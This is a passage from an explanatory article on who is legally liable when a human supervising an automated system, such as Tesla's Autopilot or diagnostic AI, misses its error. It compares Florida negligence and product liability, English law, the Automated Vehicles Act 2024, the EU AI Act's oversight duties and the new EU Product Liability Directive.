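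Liability also depends on who sues. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders and were not at fault. In most fatal Autopilot crashes the driver dies, and in most states a claimant who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing. As Marquette points out, a driver found 67 percent at fault, like McGee, would usually have collected nothing from Tesla, even with the same evidence of a defect. Florida adopted such a rule in 2023, after this crash. An operator's carelessness thus reduces what a maker pays by lowering the maker's share of fault when a bystander sues, and it can bar the claim entirely when the operator sues.

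Few of these disputes reach a jury. Tesla settled another suit over an Autopilot death in September 2026 (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). When a case settles, the court does not rule on what the manufacturer owes the person supervising its system.

### How negligence treats an operator's miss

Product liability applies to the machine's makers and sellers. A claim against the operator, or against a hospital that makes operators work too fast, is usually a claim in negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in that position would have, and thereby caused the harm. A missed error does not prove a lack of reasonable care, because careful people also miss errors.

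Courts judge professionals by what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done. This standard is close to the substitution test, but it makes less allowance for beginners. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. The newcomer who misread the fire alarm at Notre-Dame would seem blameless if compared with another newcomer, but English courts would compare him with someone who knew the job. The stricter comparison is easier to defend for compensation than for blame, because the operator's inexperience doesn't make the injury any smaller and an employer normally pays for an employee's negligence.

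The English case closest to an honest failure to notice an error, *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (2000), did not involve automation. Laboratory screeners had passed three women's cervical smears as normal, and the women later developed cancer. The trial judge asked what was on the slides, whether a careful screener could have failed to see it, and whether a competent screener who did see it could have passed the slide. The experts accepted that a screener should pass a slide only with "absolute confidence" that it was normal. The Court of Appeal upheld the findings of negligence.

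When misses are random, these questions have the same problem as the substitution test. A reviewer always wins if the court asks whether a careful person *could* have missed the error, and always loses if it asks whether a careful person *would probably* have caught it. A court that hears about one slide or scan rarely learns how many others she got right.

### When a warning is enough

Product liability law addresses the maker's responsibility when a user is inattentive. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the *risk-utility test*, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, whether they use it as the maker intended or in some other way that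 the maker could reasonably foresee. McGee's 23 strikeouts make it hard for Tesla to call his inattention unforeseeable.

A maker's usual defence is that it told people to pay attention. The American Law Institute, a private body whose legal summaries courts often follow, has published two well-known positions on what a warning achieves. In 1965 it wrote that a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and heed it. In its 1998 revision it said that a maker who can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so, and may not rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the danger in place. States differ in which approach they follow.

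A maker need not warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Judge Bloom rejected that framing in her order. She thought the question was whether it was obviously dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and Tesla's own publicity made that doubtful. In one commercial, the company had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

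She then considered the messages on the car's display, which told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. These did not mention injury or death, so she classed them as instructions rather than warnings. The owner's manual did mention both, repeatedly and clearly, but McGee had never read it. That would normally defeat a claim about inadequate warnings, since better wording cannot help someone who doesn't read it, unless the maker is the reason the person didn't read it. An expert had testified that the manual was hard to access on the car's touchscreen, so Bloom left this question to the jury as well.

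The 1998 approach fits supervised machines better, because a warning helps only with dangers that people can choose to avoid. A driver who learns that Autopilot is unsuitable for country roads can leave it off there, but learning that attention fades during long, uneventful monitoring doesn't stop it from fading.

Manufacturers are not liable for every foreseeable accident. In Florida, a product's design must not be unreasonably dangerous, but it need not be the safest possible. "Strict" liability for design therefore resembles negligence more than its name suggests, because the jury still has to compare the manufacturer's design with a better one.

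### England and Wales

English courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI. To reduce the uncertainty, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a Legal Statement in July 2026. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Its main conclusion is that existing law can handle most such harm without a special regime for AI. Courts need not follow the Statement, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes, though they have often cited the group's earlier ones.

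*Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, by Whittaker, a member of the expert group, gives the fullest summary. Professionals must use reasonable skill and care with AI, as with anything else, and may be negligent if they choose an unsuitable model or fail to test or validate its output effectively. On this reasoning, a barrister who leaves invented authorities in a submission breaches the duty of care, whether or not the court also imposes a sanction.

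A professional may also be negligent for *not* using AI, once competent colleagues would have used it. This duty could conflict with the duty to check the AI's results. A radiologist may have to use software because her profession does, and then be held liable for failing to validate its results when her hospital set the pace. Being compared with competent colleagues gives her some protection, because they work at a similar pace. She would have less protection if the court took its standard from professional guidance written for people with more time.

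Whittaker describes two ways the supervisor's employer can be liable. The first is vicarious liability, which covers the wrongs of human employees but not failures of the software. The second is a *non-delegable duty*, which an organisation cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. A National Health Service hospital trust owes its patients such a duty, so it cannot escape liability by showing that an outside developer caused a defect in its AI tool. Mills & Reeve explain that the trust can pay the patient and then claim a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

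The second route is good for patients, who can sue the one organisation they dealt with. It gives supporters of enterprise liability only part of what they want, because a non-delegable duty is a duty to make sure that somebody takes reasonable care. If the trust, the radiologist and the developer all took care and the tumour still went unseen, the patient has no claim.

Sometimes the operator is also the one who suffers the loss, as when a business relies on an AI system that it should have been checking. English courts can then reduce the operator's compensation for *contributory negligence*. Pinsent Masons quote the Statement's example of a user "failing to intervene when errors first emerged", which amounts to missing them. The reduction can never be total, so a claimant more at fault than the defendant would still recover something in England, whereas most American states would award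 nothing.

Under English law, unlike Florida's, two wrongdoers who cause the same injury are each generally liable to an innocent victim for all of it, and they settle the shares between themselves. A court that found a maker 33 percent responsible for a bystander's death would order the maker to pay the full compensation, and the maker would then have to pursue the driver for the rest. If the driver has no money, the maker bears that loss instead of the victim.

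Strict product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers few cases in which a supervisor misses a machine's error. The Act applies to "goods", and according to the Statement, a purely software system is unlikely to count. If a manufacturer builds diagnostic software into a scanner, an injured patient can claim without proving negligence. If the hospital buys the same software as an online service, the patient probably has to prove it. The difference is hard to justify. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has announced that it will review the Act, including how it treats software.

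Where strict liability does not apply, liability depends largely on how foreseeable the harm was. Whittaker reports that the developer of a narrow application is likely to be liable for a failure in it. The maker of a general-purpose model is usually unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. If hospital staff miss a model's error, whoever adapted the model for reading scans is therefore more likely to be liable than the company that trained it.

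### When the car needs no supervisor

Parliament took a different approach to cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, creates the role of *user-in-charge* for a person who sits where they could take control of a self-driving car but is not controlling it. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences arising from how it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The company that obtained authorisation for the car answers to the regulator instead.

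The Act would not have protected McGee or the operator in Tempe. Under its definition, a car travels autonomously only if nobody needs to monitor it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a system that depends on a watchful human cannot qualify. Parliament removed the supervisor's task in cars that pass this test and left the ordinary rules in place for all others. It therefore did not decide how to divide blame between a supervisor and a designer.

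An authorised car may still ask its user to take over, but it must allow enough time and cope safely if the user does not respond. A user who ignores the request loses the immunity once that time runs out. This would spare the drivers in the experiments on blame, whose cars demanded that they take over immediately. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way that could make people think it drives itself, which addresses the kind of publicity that troubled Bloom.

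The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with regulation and criminal offences, and victims rely on the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured people whether or not anyone was at fault, and can then try to recover the money from the maker. The government announced in June 2025 that it would fully implement the 2024 Act in the second half of 2027.

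### The EU's AI Act

The EU regulates the workflow directly. Its AI Act divides duties between *providers*, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their name, and *deployers*, who use it in their work. The Act's human oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring. Tools that write computer code are not normally classed as high-risk, and cars fall mostly under separate safety legislation.

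Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
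- stop the system safely.

The Act requires a second human check only for remote biometric identification, as when a camera system picks a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities have some exemptions.

Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties resemble the conditions of control that Silva Urdaneta and others have proposed, except that Article 26 has no explicit requirement about time. A deployer that gives a trained official full authority but only 40 seconds per file could claim to comply. A regulator could answer that "support" includes enough time to use that authority, but the text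 is unclear on this point.

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examine how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). The Act requires providers to make awareness of the bias possible, but much of the bias arises from the context of use, which the deployer controls. They argue that this focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes. They also question whether lawmakers should require awareness rather than regulate the risk itself, and they doubt that authorities can easily enforce a duty to make people aware. They propose that the technical standards that spell out the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

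The experiments on warnings support the doubts about relying on awareness, since people who knew that a system made errors often failed to check it. The criticism of how the Act divides duties is fair but somewhat weaker. Article 26 makes deployers responsible for training and support, and a regulator could read that to cover automation bias. But a deployer who reads the Act literally will find automation bias only among the provider's duties.

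These duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but amendments made that year postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Once they apply, a provider or deployer that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The operator faces no fine under these provisions. The Act gives an injured person no right to compensation, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

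### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

People seeking compensation from a maker will rely on the EU's new Product Liability Directive for products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product, whether it comes in a device such as a scanner or over the internet. English law distinguishes between the two. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

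Three of the directive's rules bear directly on missed errors. First, a court must consider reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a machine operator whose concentration lapses, and adds that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A maker in Tesla's position would therefore find it harder to rely on its manual than Tesla did in Florida.

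Second, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the maker's liability. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed all $129 million in compensation in *Benavides* and could have tried to recover part of it from McGee. Tesla would have owed less in total, with no punitive damages under the directive, but the plaintiffs' compensation would not have depended on what McGee could pay. The rule protects bystanders and patients, but a court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person is the careless operator.

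Third, the directive makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm. Breaches of Article 14 may therefore matter in compensation claims, even though the AI Act itself creates no right to compensation.

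The directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so someone whom a bank wrongly refuses a loan cannot use it. It also does not cover a hospital that runs the software badly, unless the hospital has substantially modified the product. A machine error is not always a defect. Software that misses one tumour in a hundred may be as safe as the public is entitled to expect, in which case a patient whose tumour it missed has no claim against its maker.

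That patient would do no better under most of the other laws. If the operator was careful, the workflow was reasonable and the product had no defects, only the British rule for self-driving cars guarantees payment, and it applies where nobody was supposed to be supervising. The table shows who may be liable when an operator misses an error and someone is hurt.

| Regime | Operator | Organisation that uses the system | Maker |
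|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Liable if careless, for his or her own share | Liable for careless employees and for its own carelessness | Liable for its share if a defective design or inadequate warning contributed |
| English negligence law | Liable if below the standard of a competent person in the role | Liable for careless employees and its own carelessness, and sometimes for a contractor's | Liable if careless and the harm was foreseeable |
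| UK Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Not liable | Not liable as a user | Liable without proof of carelessness for defective goods, but probably not for pure software |
| British law on authorised self-driving cars | Immune from driving offences while the car drives itself | The car's insurer pays the victims | Answers to the regulator, and the insurer may recover money from it |
| EU AI Act | No fine under the oversight rules | Fine if it fails to assign competent, trained and supported people | Fine if people cannot oversee the system effectively |
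| EU Product Liability Directive | Not liable | Not liable unless it substantially modified the product | Liable in full for harm from a defect, even if the operator was also careless |
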